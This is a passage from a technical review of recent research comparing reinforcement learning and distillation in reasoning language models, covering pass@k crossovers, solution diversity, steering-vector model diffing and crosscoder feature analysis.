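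Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested that model and others and found two problems with both sides' measurements. First, evaluators cut off answers that exceed a length limit and usually mark them wrong, which favours RL-trained models because they tend to write more compactly than the models they started from. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers but only 2.0% of those from ProRL's model. Second, estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang required evidence that the RL-trained model was ahead at some k and behind at a larger one, with error bands that hold for all values of k at once. Of nine public RL-trained models tested at the usual length limits, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of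 models tested.

Yang then ran a cleaner test, with 1,060 competition problems and a limit of 32,768 tokens. With enough attempts, somewhere between 12 and 63, ProRL's model fell behind the distilled model it had started from. So did DeepScaleR-1.5B, another model trained with RL from the same distilled model. Two 7B models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, showed no reliable loss. Prolonged training therefore did not eliminate the crossover at 1.5B, and there may be no crossover at 7B.

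The losses were concentrated in a few problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved two of the AIME 2024 problems equally often, 14 times in 128. ProRL's model solved one of them 105 times in 128 and never solved the other. RL improved average accuracy on hard problems. But the RL-trained model never solved 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, and these accounted for the whole deficit at large k. On these problems, it nearly always finished its reasoning and kept giving the same wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. Most remained unsolved even when the model was given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

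Yang also trained several copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four with versions of GRPO and others with SFT, and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four GRPO copies solved fewer problems than the base model from around 200 attempts onward, while the SFT copies solved more than the base model throughout. Because all the copies share a base model, this is better evidence of a difference between the methods than any comparison of released models.

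Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that the loss is unavoidable. Liu treats a model as choosing among a fixed list of strategies, and shows that idealized RL multiplies the probability of each strategy by a factor that grows exponentially with its average success:

$$w_j \propto w_{0,j}\, e^{\tau f_j}$$

Here w_{0,j} is the base model's probability of choosing strategy j, f_j is that strategy's average success over all problems, and τ measures the amount of training. Suppose algebra solves eight problems in ten, geometry solves the other two, and neither works on the other's problems. A base model that picks algebra 80% of the time has a pass@1 of 68%. If RL raises that share to 95%, pass@1 rises to 77%, but the chance of solving a geometry problem falls from 20% to 5% per attempt, and pass@20 over the whole test falls from nearly 100% to about 93%.

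Liu proves that any gain in pass@1 must reduce the model's success on some problem if each strategy is the only one that works on some of the problems. If the hardest problems also depend on strategies with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained model in pass@k at large k. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can shift to it without loss.

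Liu's theorem assumes that RL changes only which strategy the model picks, not how well it carries a strategy out. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the two separately and found that both change. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. A solver program can list every valid solution, so they could count how many the model found. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Zhou and Li then supplied the first number and operation of a particular solution and let the model continue. It completed the solution 11.3% of the time at step 50 and 21.2% of the time at step 275. The model had become better at carrying out approaches that it now rarely started on its own. Liu's theorem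 excludes this kind of gain by assumption, so its conclusion that RL can't extend a model's abilities follows partly from that assumption.

The choice of comparison point matters here too. The untrained model rarely produced a validly formatted answer, and its pass@256 was 22.8%. Pass@256 rose to 59.6% by step 50, then fell to 38.5% by step 275. RL therefore appears to widen the range of problems the model can solve if measured from the start of training, but to narrow it if measured from step 50.

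RL can also raise both measures when combined with guidance from a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds teacher guidance on those problems, and then applies RL. Pass@1 and pass@256 both rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek starting models. Because the teacher supplied part of the new material, this is weaker evidence of what RL can do by itself.

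The disagreement has narrowed since 2025. Ordinary RLVR on small models mostly makes existing solutions more likely, and a small share of problems gets worse. It remains open whether this is a property of RL or of these particular runs. Zhou and Li report that Olmo 3's RL stage, which came after SFT and preference training, raised average pass@1 on six benchmarks from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%. This suggests that the runs matter a good deal, though 64 attempts may be too few to reveal a crossover. In Yang's cleaner test, the two released 1.5B models fell behind within about 60 attempts, but the GRPO copies that Yang trained did so only at around 200. The models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't establish a limit on RL in general.

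### How many different solutions a model writes

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model has one way of solving it or twenty. Matsutani and colleagues looked at the solutions themselves, using the 1.5B, 7B and 14B groups of models with a shared base. They drew 256 answers per problem from each model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, another American contest. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers with chrF, which compares short strings of characters:

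$$\text{chrF}_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

P is the share of the first text's strings that also occur in the second, R is the share of the second's that occur in the first, and β sets the weight given to R. A clustering algorithm then merged similar answers step by step and stopped at a similarity of 60 out of 100. The researchers clustered correct and incorrect answers separately and counted each remaining cluster as one distinct solution.

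RL sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, but it also reduced the number of distinct correct ones. SFT added correct solutions and kept the wrong ones. RL after SFT removed many of those wrong solutions. Matsutani and colleagues offer this as the reason SFT followed by RL works so well.

The drop in distinct wrong solutions under RL and the rise in distinct correct ones under SFT are partly to be expected, because a model that gives more correct answers has more chances to produce different correct solutions and fewer chances to produce different wrong ones. The drop in distinct correct solutions under RL is more informative, because it happened while the number of correct answers was rising. Some of the variety in the distilled models may be variety of wording, since chrF compares characters and can count two write-ups of the same method as different solutions.

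The Countdown experiments avoid that problem because each solution is an arithmetic expression. After Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on solutions listed by the solver, it found 70.9% of all valid solutions, with a pass@1 of 33.3%. The same starting model trained with GRPO found 26.8%, with a pass@1 of 42.9%. With SFT, the share of solutions found was 47.1% when the training text showed one solution per problem and 76.6% when it showed eight. DeepSeek's distillation data also contained several solutions per problem, which may help explain the variety in its distilled models' solutions.

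### Graphs of reasoning steps

Matsutani and colleagues also split the answers into sentences and converted each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. They sorted the vectors from all four models in a group into 2,000 clusters. Each cluster became a node in a graph, standing for one kind of reasoning step, such as setting up an equation or checking a result. Whenever a model moved from one kind of step to another, they drew an arrow between the two nodes. Each model's 256 answers to a problem gave one graph, and the graphs were directly comparable because the models in a group shared the same nodes.

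They ranked the nodes by how often each model visited them. The frequencies fell off roughly exponentially with rank R:

$$X(R) \propto e^{-\lambda R}$$

A larger λ means the model relies more heavily on the steps it visits most. RL raised this decay rate about 2.5 times, and SFT cut it to about a third. Suppose λ is 0.01 in a base model, so that a step 100 places down the ranking gets 37% as many visits as the top one. After RL it would get about 8%, and after SFT about 72%. The pattern was the same for a node's number of connections and for its betweenness centrality, which measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two other nodes.

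The graphs also differed in shape. The base models' graphs had separate communities with few links between them. RL produced graphs dominated by a few hubs, while SFT linked the communities into one well-connected graph. Within groups of four nodes, however, the RL and SFT models looked much alike, since both had more loops than the base model. Loops appear when a model returns to an earlier kind of step, as when it checks or backtracks. Counting only these returns would not have revealed the larger difference in overall shape.

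Longer answers probably account for some of the flattening under SFT, because they have room for more kinds of step. In tests by Hu, Lu and colleagues, the distilled 32B model averaged 13,975 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, compared with 1,148 for its base model. The training data also weren't matched between the two methods. But Matsutani and colleagues got the same pattern when they repeated the SFT at 1.5B with a small public dataset that has one solution per problem, so the result doesn't depend on DeepSeek's particular data.

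### Whose habits the text shows

Hu, Lu and colleagues counted words in answers to AIME 2024. Their distilled model wrote like R1, often using "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". These words were almost absent from the answers of the RL-trained DAPO-32B, which used numbered steps and the formal style of its base model. RL seemed to change the frequency of words that the base model already used, but had little effect on words it rarely used.

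This can't be true of zero-RL in general, because such words became much more frequent in R1-Zero during training. The difference may come from the base model, since R1-Zero's was about twenty times the size of Qwen2.5-32B.

Word counts are weak evidence about reasoning if the words don't affect the model's answers, so Hu, Lu and colleagues blocked the distilled model from producing them. Its score fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 93.8% to 91.7% on the easier MATH-500. In some answers, the model expressed the same doubts in Chinese instead.

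They also had GPT-4o count two behaviours, which together they call flexible reasoning: trying a different angle on the problem, and reflecting on whether the current approach is working. The distilled model averaged 7.9 instances of the first and 7.6 of the second per AIME 2024 answer, far more than the zero-RL models. With the words blocked, its counts fell to 4.4 and 4.6, still above the zero-RL models, so it had learned more than which words to use. However, its answers were about 1.4 times as long as those of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and nearly twelve times as long as those of SimpleRL-Zoo-32B, so length explains at least part of the gap in counts per answer.

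In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared students with their teacher more directly. They used a language model to convert each chain of thought into a tree of partial solutions and a record of the moves between them, with each move labelled as calculating, verifying or backtracking. People checked the conversions of R1's answers to MATH-500 and found them right 81% of the time. Two scores then compare a pair of models, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Tree similarity measures whether the models break problems down in the same way, and jump similarity measures whether one kind of move tends to follow another in the same pattern.

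| Similarity to R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, tree | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| MATH-500, jump | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Game of 24, tree | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Game of 24, jump | 0.873 | 0.905 |

Game of 24 is a puzzle like Countdown in which the target is always 24. The student is closer to R1 than its base model is on every measure. On MATH-500, distillation closed almost half of the remaining gap to R1 in the pattern of moves but hardly changed how the model broke problems down. The student picked up R1's habits of checking and backtracking, but a given attempt at a solution was no more likely to succeed.

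Zeng and colleagues also compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with QwQ-32B, which they describe as RL-trained, and found more exploration and verification in QwQ-32B. Hu, Lu and colleagues had found less of both in zero-RL models than in distilled models from the same base. The two results are compatible if QwQ-32B learned these habits from SFT and RL then strengthened them. But QwQ-32B's training history is disputed, so it is a poor basis for conclusions about RL.

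RL's effect on these habits also depends on the task. When Zeng and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on Game of 24, it made longer jumps between different approaches as training went on. A larger one trained on mathematics made shorter jumps and succeeded more often per attempt. This exploration happens within a single answer. It differs from the variety across many answers that pass@k reflects, and a model can gain one while losing the other.

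### What similar scores can hide

R1 and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta have similar accuracy on the two ReJump tasks. R1 reaches that accuracy by trying more candidate solutions and moving further between them, while Grok tries fewer and gets a larger share of them right.

A distilled model and a zero-RL model can have similar accuracy but differ in how varied their solutions are. In Zhou and Li's tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 52.6% on six mathematics benchmarks and SimpleRL-Zoo-7B averaged 51.0%. But 87% of the distilled model's answers to a problem followed a distinct sequence of calculations, compared with 44% of the zero-RL model's. The two models started from different Qwen bases, and longer answers are more likely to count as distinct. On a problem about how many cookies somebody baked last year, the base model of SimpleRL-Zoo-7B worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59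 correct answers. After RL, the model never did so in 64 attempts, and nearly always set up an equation instead.

A low score can also mislead. DAPO-32B scored 68.0% on MATH-500, slightly below its base model, although it was three times as accurate as the base model on AIME 2024. Hu, Lu and colleagues traced the low score to DAPO-32B's training problems, which all had whole-number answers. On one MATH-500 problem, the model worked out the correct answer, 3/56, but then gave a whole number as its final answer.

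## Does training reuse the base model's mechanisms or add new ones?

With enough attempts, a base model can solve most of the problems that its RL-trained version solves. This suggests that RL draws on abilities the base model already has. But counting correct answers doesn't reveal how either model reaches them, so the RL-trained model might still use mechanisms that the base model lacks.

The most direct test so far comes from Venhoff and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They take a base model and try to rebuild its trained version without changing any weights. They add steering vectors to the base model's activations, use the trained model to decide when to add them, and measure how much of the trained model's accuracy comes back. They call this constructive model diffing. (Model diffing is the general term for finding what changed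 inside a model between two stages of training.)

If a few added directions recover most of the accuracy, the base model could presumably already carry out the steps of reasoning and only failed to use them at the right times. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use these steps, while distillation adds new mechanisms.

They tested nine pairs, each with a base model and a trained model. Four of the trained models are zero-RL (the Open-Reasoner-Zero series at 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters), four are R1-Distill models (at 1.5, 8, 14 and 32 billion), and the ninth is QwQ-32B, which they class as mixed.

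### Building the hybrid model

The method starts by sorting the steps in the trained model's reasoning into categories. Venhoff and colleagues gave trained models 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects, and split the resulting reasoning into 430,122 sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained sparse autoencoders on the averages. These autoencoders have 5 to 15 features, compared with thousands in most, and use only three to describe each sentence, so each feature comes to represent a broad category of reasoning step.

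OpenAI's language model o4-mini then named the categories from example sentences. The smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model has ten categories, including "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", "Answer Declarations" and "Legal Findings and Conclusions". Each trained model gets its own autoencoder and therefore its own list of categories.

The categories seem meaningful. A person who labelled the 15 categories of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B without seeing o4-mini's labels agreed fully with it on eight, partly on six, and disagreed on one. It is less clear whether the categories are stable. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained that autoencoder with five random seeds, 93% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular). But they also report that features within a single autoencoder tended to be nearly parallel,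 with similarities close to 1. When features are that similar, almost any feature from one run would match almost any feature from another.

Next comes a steering vector for each category. The trained model writes solutions to 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and the base model reads them. At each position, the researchers compare the base model's most probable next token with the one the trained model actually wrote. Suppose a solution runs "so x = 12. Wait" and the base model would have put "Therefore" after the full stop. The two models disagree there. The autoencoder reads the trained model's activations at that point and assigns a category, perhaps one for self-checking. Training then adjusts the vector for that category so that adding it to the base model's activations makes "Wait" more likely. In symbols, the base model's activation h at position p becomes

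$$h_p' = h_p + \alpha(h_p, c)\,V_c$$

where V_c is the vector for category c and α is a strength, never negative, that a small extra network computes from the activation. Only the vectors and this small network learn anything. The researchers trained three sets of vectors for each pair and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions.

In the hybrid model, the base model generates the answer while the trained model processes the same text. Where the trained model would have produced a different token, its activations determine the category, and the matching vector steers the base model. Elsewhere, the base model continues without steering.

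In one published example, the problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x between 0 and 1. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, gets it wrong. With vectors trained on Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the hybrid first gets 1, writes that this looks too low, and tries specific values. It finds that a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 satisfy the condition at the three points it checks, and gives the correct answer, 17. The vectors acted on about 12% of the tokens.

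### How much accuracy comes back

The score for a hybrid is the share of the distance between base and trained model that it covers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where A is accuracy. The fairest comparison is between the two 32B pairs that share Qwen2.5-32B as their base. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they come out as follows.

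| Trained model | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Trained (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32 |

The hybrid gains 26.0 of a possible 27.7 points for the RL-trained model, but only 9.0 of 28.2 for the distilled model. The two trained models score almost the same, so the gap can't come from one of them being much better at these problems.

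Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of about 76% for RL and 11% for SFT. The SFT average appears to include QwQ-32B. The four purely distilled pairs average about 8.5%, which would put QwQ-32B at roughly 20%. Counting QwQ-32B as RL-trained instead would lower the RL average to about 65%, still far above the average for the distilled pairs.

More steering didn't help the distilled pairs. The vectors acted on 5% to 12% of tokens for the RL-trained models and on 12% to 24% for the distilled ones. At 32B on GSM8K, the shares were 11.5% for the RL-trained model and 23.3% for the distilled one.

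Recovery is below average on MATH-500, where the method leaves about half of the gap unrecovered for the larger RL pairs. On grade-school problems, RL seems to have added little beyond better timing of the base model's own steps, but on competition problems the method fails to capture part of the gain. RL may also improve how well the model carries out a step, as Zhou and Li found on Countdown. Alternatively, fifteen categories may be too coarse for harder mathematics, or small errors may build up over longer answers. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

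Gap recovered is also unstable when the gap is small. Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B improved on its base by only 19.5 points on MATH-500, so an error of two points in the hybrid's accuracy changes the recovery figure by about ten percentage points. The measure makes no sense when training lowers accuracy. In the October 2025 version of the paper, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the hybrid both scored 80.8% on GSM8K, three points below the base model. The formula gives a recovery of 100% in this case, even though the hybrid did worse than the base. Venhoff and colleagues sensibly entered it as zero.

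Prompts also account for some of the gap. The base and hybrid models were given only the question, while the trained models were also told to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The researchers kept the base prompt minimal so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors. But a base model might do better if asked to work in steps and state its answer clearly. With the smallest RL pair, about 30% of the steering went into "Answer Declarations". If a sentence of instructions could have the same effect, that would still support the idea that the base model can reason, but it would also suggest that part of what RL added is rather modest.

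### A claim that changed

In October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues posted an earlier version under the same title, with a different conclusion. They argued that RLVR mainly teaches models when to use existing abilities, and suggested that distillation may do the same for smaller models. They had not tested a single zero-RL model. The evidence came from four distilled models and QwQ-32B, with these results on MATH-500:

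| Trained model | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Trained (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 |

(The last two rows have the same base model. The four-point difference between its scores gives some idea of the noise.)

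In a later abstract on the ICML site, Venhoff and colleagues report five RL-trained and four distilled models, so they had apparently added the Open-Reasoner-Zero series and still classed QwQ-32B as RL-trained. In the final abstract, they describe QwQ-32B as the only mixed model and write that distillation "installs" mechanisms. They kept the title, although "thinking models learn when" now describes only the RL-trained models.

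The large changes in the numbers for the same models are more troubling than the narrowing of the claim, which is normal as evidence comes in. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's recovery on GSM8K was 81.8% in October and is 32% in the final version. QwQ-32B's recovery was 91% on MATH-500, but the final version places it among the distilled models.

The procedure changed between the October and final versions. The October hybrid had an extra "bias" vector, which belonged to no category and captured general features of the trained model's output. It also tried several steering strengths at each steered token and kept the token to which the trained model assigned the highest probability, so the trained model helped choose the words. In the final version, the small network sets the strength, and the training procedure has no bias vector. The prompts also differ, because the October base models got a chain-of-thought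 prompt.

This matters because the trained model can pass knowledge to the hybrid through its choices. Venhoff and colleagues argued in October that fifteen vectors carry too little information for that, but repeated choices among them could carry enough. Each choice can convey up to 3.9 bits, and a 500-token answer with 12% of its tokens steered involves 60 choices, or more than 200 bits. Ten bits are enough to specify a whole number below 1,000. The vectors are unlikely to spell out answers, since nothing in the training encourages the models to use them as a code. But the trained model may still be steering the base model away from mistakes, and so contributing more than timing. The final version closes off part of this channel, but the trained model still determines at every position whether to intervene.

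Three control runs from October, all on QwQ-32B and MATH-500, show what the gain consisted of.

| Hybrid | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model alone) | 63.4 |
| Bias vector only | 76.8 |
| Bias vector, random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2 |
| Bias vector, trained vectors for randomly chosen categories | 77.8 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 |

Venhoff and colleagues read this as evidence that both the particular vectors and their timing matter, and the drop of about seven points supports that. But the bias vector by itself produced 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Choosing the right category at the right moment added 6.6 points over choosing at random, less than a third of the total. For this pair, most of the benefit came from a general push towards writing like a reasoning model, which has little to do with when to use a particular mechanism.

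In *Reproducibility Report*, Nasvytis (2025) made the one outside attempt to reproduce the October results, rebuilding the smallest pair, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its base, and testing it on 500 GSM8K problems. The base model scored 78.4%, the distilled model 70.2% and the hybrid 59.4%, whereas Venhoff and colleagues had found the hybrid only three points below the base. Nasvytis graded answers with a program that extracts the final number, and an early check of ten answers showed that a program of this kind could miss correct ones because of their formatting. An improved program reduced this problem, but the hybrid still fell short, and Nasvytis doesn't rule out a bug. This was the only pair for which the original hybrid had shown no gain on GSM8K, so the result is weak evidence about the larger models.

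### Does low recovery mean a new mechanism?

High recovery is more informative than low recovery. If steering the base model recovers a trained model's accuracy, the base model can do most of the computation, because the vectors and the network that scales them are tiny compared with the model. If steering fails, the base model may lack the mechanism, or the researchers may have failed to find the vectors that would activate it. In their summary for general readers, Venhoff and colleagues take the failure with distilled models to mean that training taught new skills, which is the weaker part of their argument.

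Their second piece of evidence is that when they trained the vectors, the loss fell much lower for the purely RL-trained models than for the others, so the vectors were better at getting the base model to produce those models' tokens. They describe this finding as independent of the recovery scores, but it isn't fully independent, because the hybrids use the same vectors and poorly trained vectors would give both a high loss and a low recovery. Style could also explain the difference. RL-trained models tend to stay closer to their base model's style than R1's students do, so the base model should need less steering to imitate them, whatever mechanisms produce the text.

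The vectors for distilled models were plausibly poor. Venhoff and colleagues cut the solutions used for training at 2,048 tokens, but the samples used to train DeepSeek's distilled models average more than twice that length. For many problems, the vectors may therefore have been trained on only the opening of a solution, without its later checks and corrections. The steering is consistent with this. In the hybrid built from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 82% of the steering on MATH-500 belonged to the category "Problem Restatement". A base model repeatedly steered to restate the question is unlikely to solve it, so its failure is little evidence about whether it could have backtracked or verified a result.

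Each category also gets only one direction, so the method could fail to produce a behaviour that is present in the base model but depends on several directions or on changes at several layers. And despite its faults, the October hybrid did recover most of the GSM8K gap for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from the same base model.

Work on single behaviours suggests that there may be more possibilities than reusing old mechanisms or adding new ones. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, showed that R1-Distill models backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more often when a direction for that behaviour is added to their activations, and less often when it is subtracted. Those directions came from the distilled models, so the experiment did not show whether the base models had them too.

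In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues studied that question for backtracking. They computed one steering vector from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, and another from those of its distilled version, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The two vectors were mostly parallel, and both worked best around layer 10 of 32. Adding either vector to the distilled model made it backtrack, with about the same effect, but adding either to the base model did not.

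So the base model already represented something connected with backtracking, but that representation didn't make it backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction represents a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently. They call this repurposing and say it partly explains the behaviour. Kim and colleagues cite one of the two papers for the view that distillation implants new mechanisms and the other for the view that it repurposes existing directions.

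The papers conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things as a mechanism. For Venhoff and colleagues, a base model has a mechanism if a vector can make it *perform* the behaviour. By that test, Llama-3.1-8B has no mechanism for backtracking, and their October hybrid for this pair recovered only 3.5% of the gap on MATH-500. Ward and colleagues look for a representation, and the base model already had one. Distillation seems to have added a connection from that representation to the behaviour. Whether to call this a new mechanism is partly a matter of wording, but the distinction between having a representation and acting on it matters in practice. A researcher who finds the same backtracking direction in a distilled model and its base still can't assume that the base model or its RL-trained version uses it.

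Researchers can use crosscoders, autoencoders that learn one shared set of features for two models, to look for new representations without relying on successful steering.

### How far the contrast reaches

The 32B result is hard to dismiss entirely. The same procedure, applied to the same base model and two trained models of equal accuracy, recovered 94% of the gap for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and 32% for the distilled model. Something about Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B makes it much easier to imitate with a handful of directions. This would be true even if every distilled model's vectors were poor, because it would still need explaining why good vectors are so much easier to find for RL-trained models.

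The comparison is less controlled outside the 32B group, because the two 1.5B models have different bases and the 8B distilled model comes from a different family. All four RL-trained models come from one project with one recipe, so "RL" here means PPO on Qwen2.5 with no penalty for moving away from the base. All the accuracy tests are in mathematics. The categories came from questions in many subjects, including law, but nobody has checked whether steering recovers legal or scientific reasoning. The third benchmark, 1,000 further problems from the MATH collection, comes from the same pool as half of the training questions.

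Separate evidence for the "when" half of the hypothesis comes from models that have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning, and a direct mode, in which they just answer. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applied RL only in the direct mode, and accuracy in that mode rose. Interventions on weights, activations and attention heads linked much of the improvement to thinking-mode behaviour that had become easier to express in the direct mode. RL had changed the models' access to an ability they already had, but that ability may not have come from pretraining, because the models had learned to reason at length before this RL began.

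That qualification applies to most of the models people care about. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 were trained with SFT and then RL. For DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers trained specialist models the same way, then used them as teachers for on-policy distillation into a single student. Among the nine pairs, QwQ-32B is the closest to these models, and it behaved like the distilled ones.

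If that holds generally, the mechanisms that SFT adds survive later RL, and a distilled model is a better guide than Open-Reasoner-Zero to what a frontier model contains. So far the evidence is one model, whose training history is disputed and whose recovery score fell sharply between two versions of the same paper. QwQ's writing style could also explain the result. Its output includes self-talk much like that of the models distilled from R1. "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins" are among its three most-steered categories, and similar categories rank high for two of the distilled models but for none of the RL-trained ones. The hybrid method may work poorly on any model that writes this way, regardless of how it was trained.

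The result also doesn't show what RL did to QwQ after SFT, because the gap between the base model and the finished model includes the effects of both stages. A better test would use R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model, as the base and AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia trained from it with RL, as the trained model. If RL mainly teaches timing even after SFT, steering the distilled model should recover most of the gap between the two.

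## Do the two kinds of model represent different features?

If distillation adds mechanisms to a model, some of them may show up as features that its base model lacks. Researchers can look for such features with crosscoders, but some of the method's errors could exaggerate the difference between distillation and RL.

### One dictionary for two models

A researcher runs the same text through a base model and its trained version and records the activations of both at the same layer. For each token, the crosscoder's encoder turns the two activation vectors into a single list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Two decoders, one for each model, then rebuild the activations from that list:

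$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{A}a^{A} + W^{B}a^{B} + b\right), \qquad \hat{a}^{i} = \sum_k f_k\, d_k^{i} + c^{i}$$

Here a^A and a^B are the activations of the base and trained models, f_k is the strength of feature k, and d_k^i is that feature's direction in model i. The b and c terms are constants. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{i} \|a^{i} - \hat{a}^{i}\|^2 + \beta \sum_k f_k \left(\|d_k^{A}\| + \|d_k^{B}\|\right)$$

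The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features or long directions.

A feature has one strength per token but two directions, and their lengths show how much it contributes to each model's activations. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, turn this into a normalized relative norm:

$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\|d_k^{B}\|_1}{\|d_k^{A}\|_1 + \|d_k^{B}\|_1}$$

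The subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose activations had only two entries, and a feature that fires on "Wait" had the direction (0.3, −0.1) in the base model and (0.9, 0.7) in the trained one. When the feature fires with strength 2, it adds (0.6, −0.2) to the base model's reconstructed activation and (1.8, 1.4) to the trained model's. The norms of the two directions are 0.4 and 1.6, so the NRN is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8, which means the feature belongs mostly to the trained model. A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, a value near 1 means only the trained model has it, and a value near 0 means only the base model has it.

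### How shared features come to look specific

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed two ways that the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. If a single feature contributes a vector of length c to a model's activation whenever it fires, the best reconstruction under the loss above has length c − β/2, or zero if that is negative. Suppose β is 2 and the feature contributes a length of 3 in the trained model and 0.8 in the base model. The crosscoder shrinks these to 2 and 0. The NRN is then 1, as though the base model lacked the feature, when the true value is 3/3.8, or about 0.79.

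The other is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction, of length 1, and it fires with strength 2. One shared feature incurs a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by β. The crosscoder could instead learn a base-only feature and a trained-only feature, with a total penalty of 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4. The reconstruction is also identical, so the loss does not favour the shared feature.

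The remedy is to change the sparsity rule. Instead of penalizing length, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, up to a fixed average number per token, so splitting a concept in two takes two of those places instead of one. Minder and colleagues also devised a check called latent scaling. For a feature that supposedly belongs to the trained model, they measure how strongly its direction is present in each model's activations. They count the feature as a false positive if its presence in the base model is more than 0.6 times its presence in the trained model.

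| Trained model | Specific features, length penalty | Of these, false | Specific features, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat version | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Meditron3, a medical version of Gemma chat | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The model in the last row was trained with RL starting from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the better crosscoder found no feature in it that the distilled model lacked. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, also found none in another RL-trained descendant of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, though in a separate experiment they found none after SFT either. So RL after distillation seems to leave the set of features mostly unchanged. This supports using R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to learn what features its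 RL-trained descendants have. But it doesn't distinguish RL from other training, because the medical version of Gemma had no features specific to it either.

A count of zero may also be too low. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delta-Crosscoder* that a standard crosscoder uses its limited capacity for features that are common in both models and tends to miss small, rare changes, even with BatchTopK. In an example from Minder and colleagues, training favours a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a feature that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. Kassem and colleagues added a loss term that encourages the crosscoder to explain the difference between the two models' activations. In ten models given narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts, this version found features that controlled the new behaviour where standard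 crosscoders had failed. None of the ten was a reasoning model, but RL tends to make small changes, which a standard crosscoder could also miss.

### Imitation and RL from the same base

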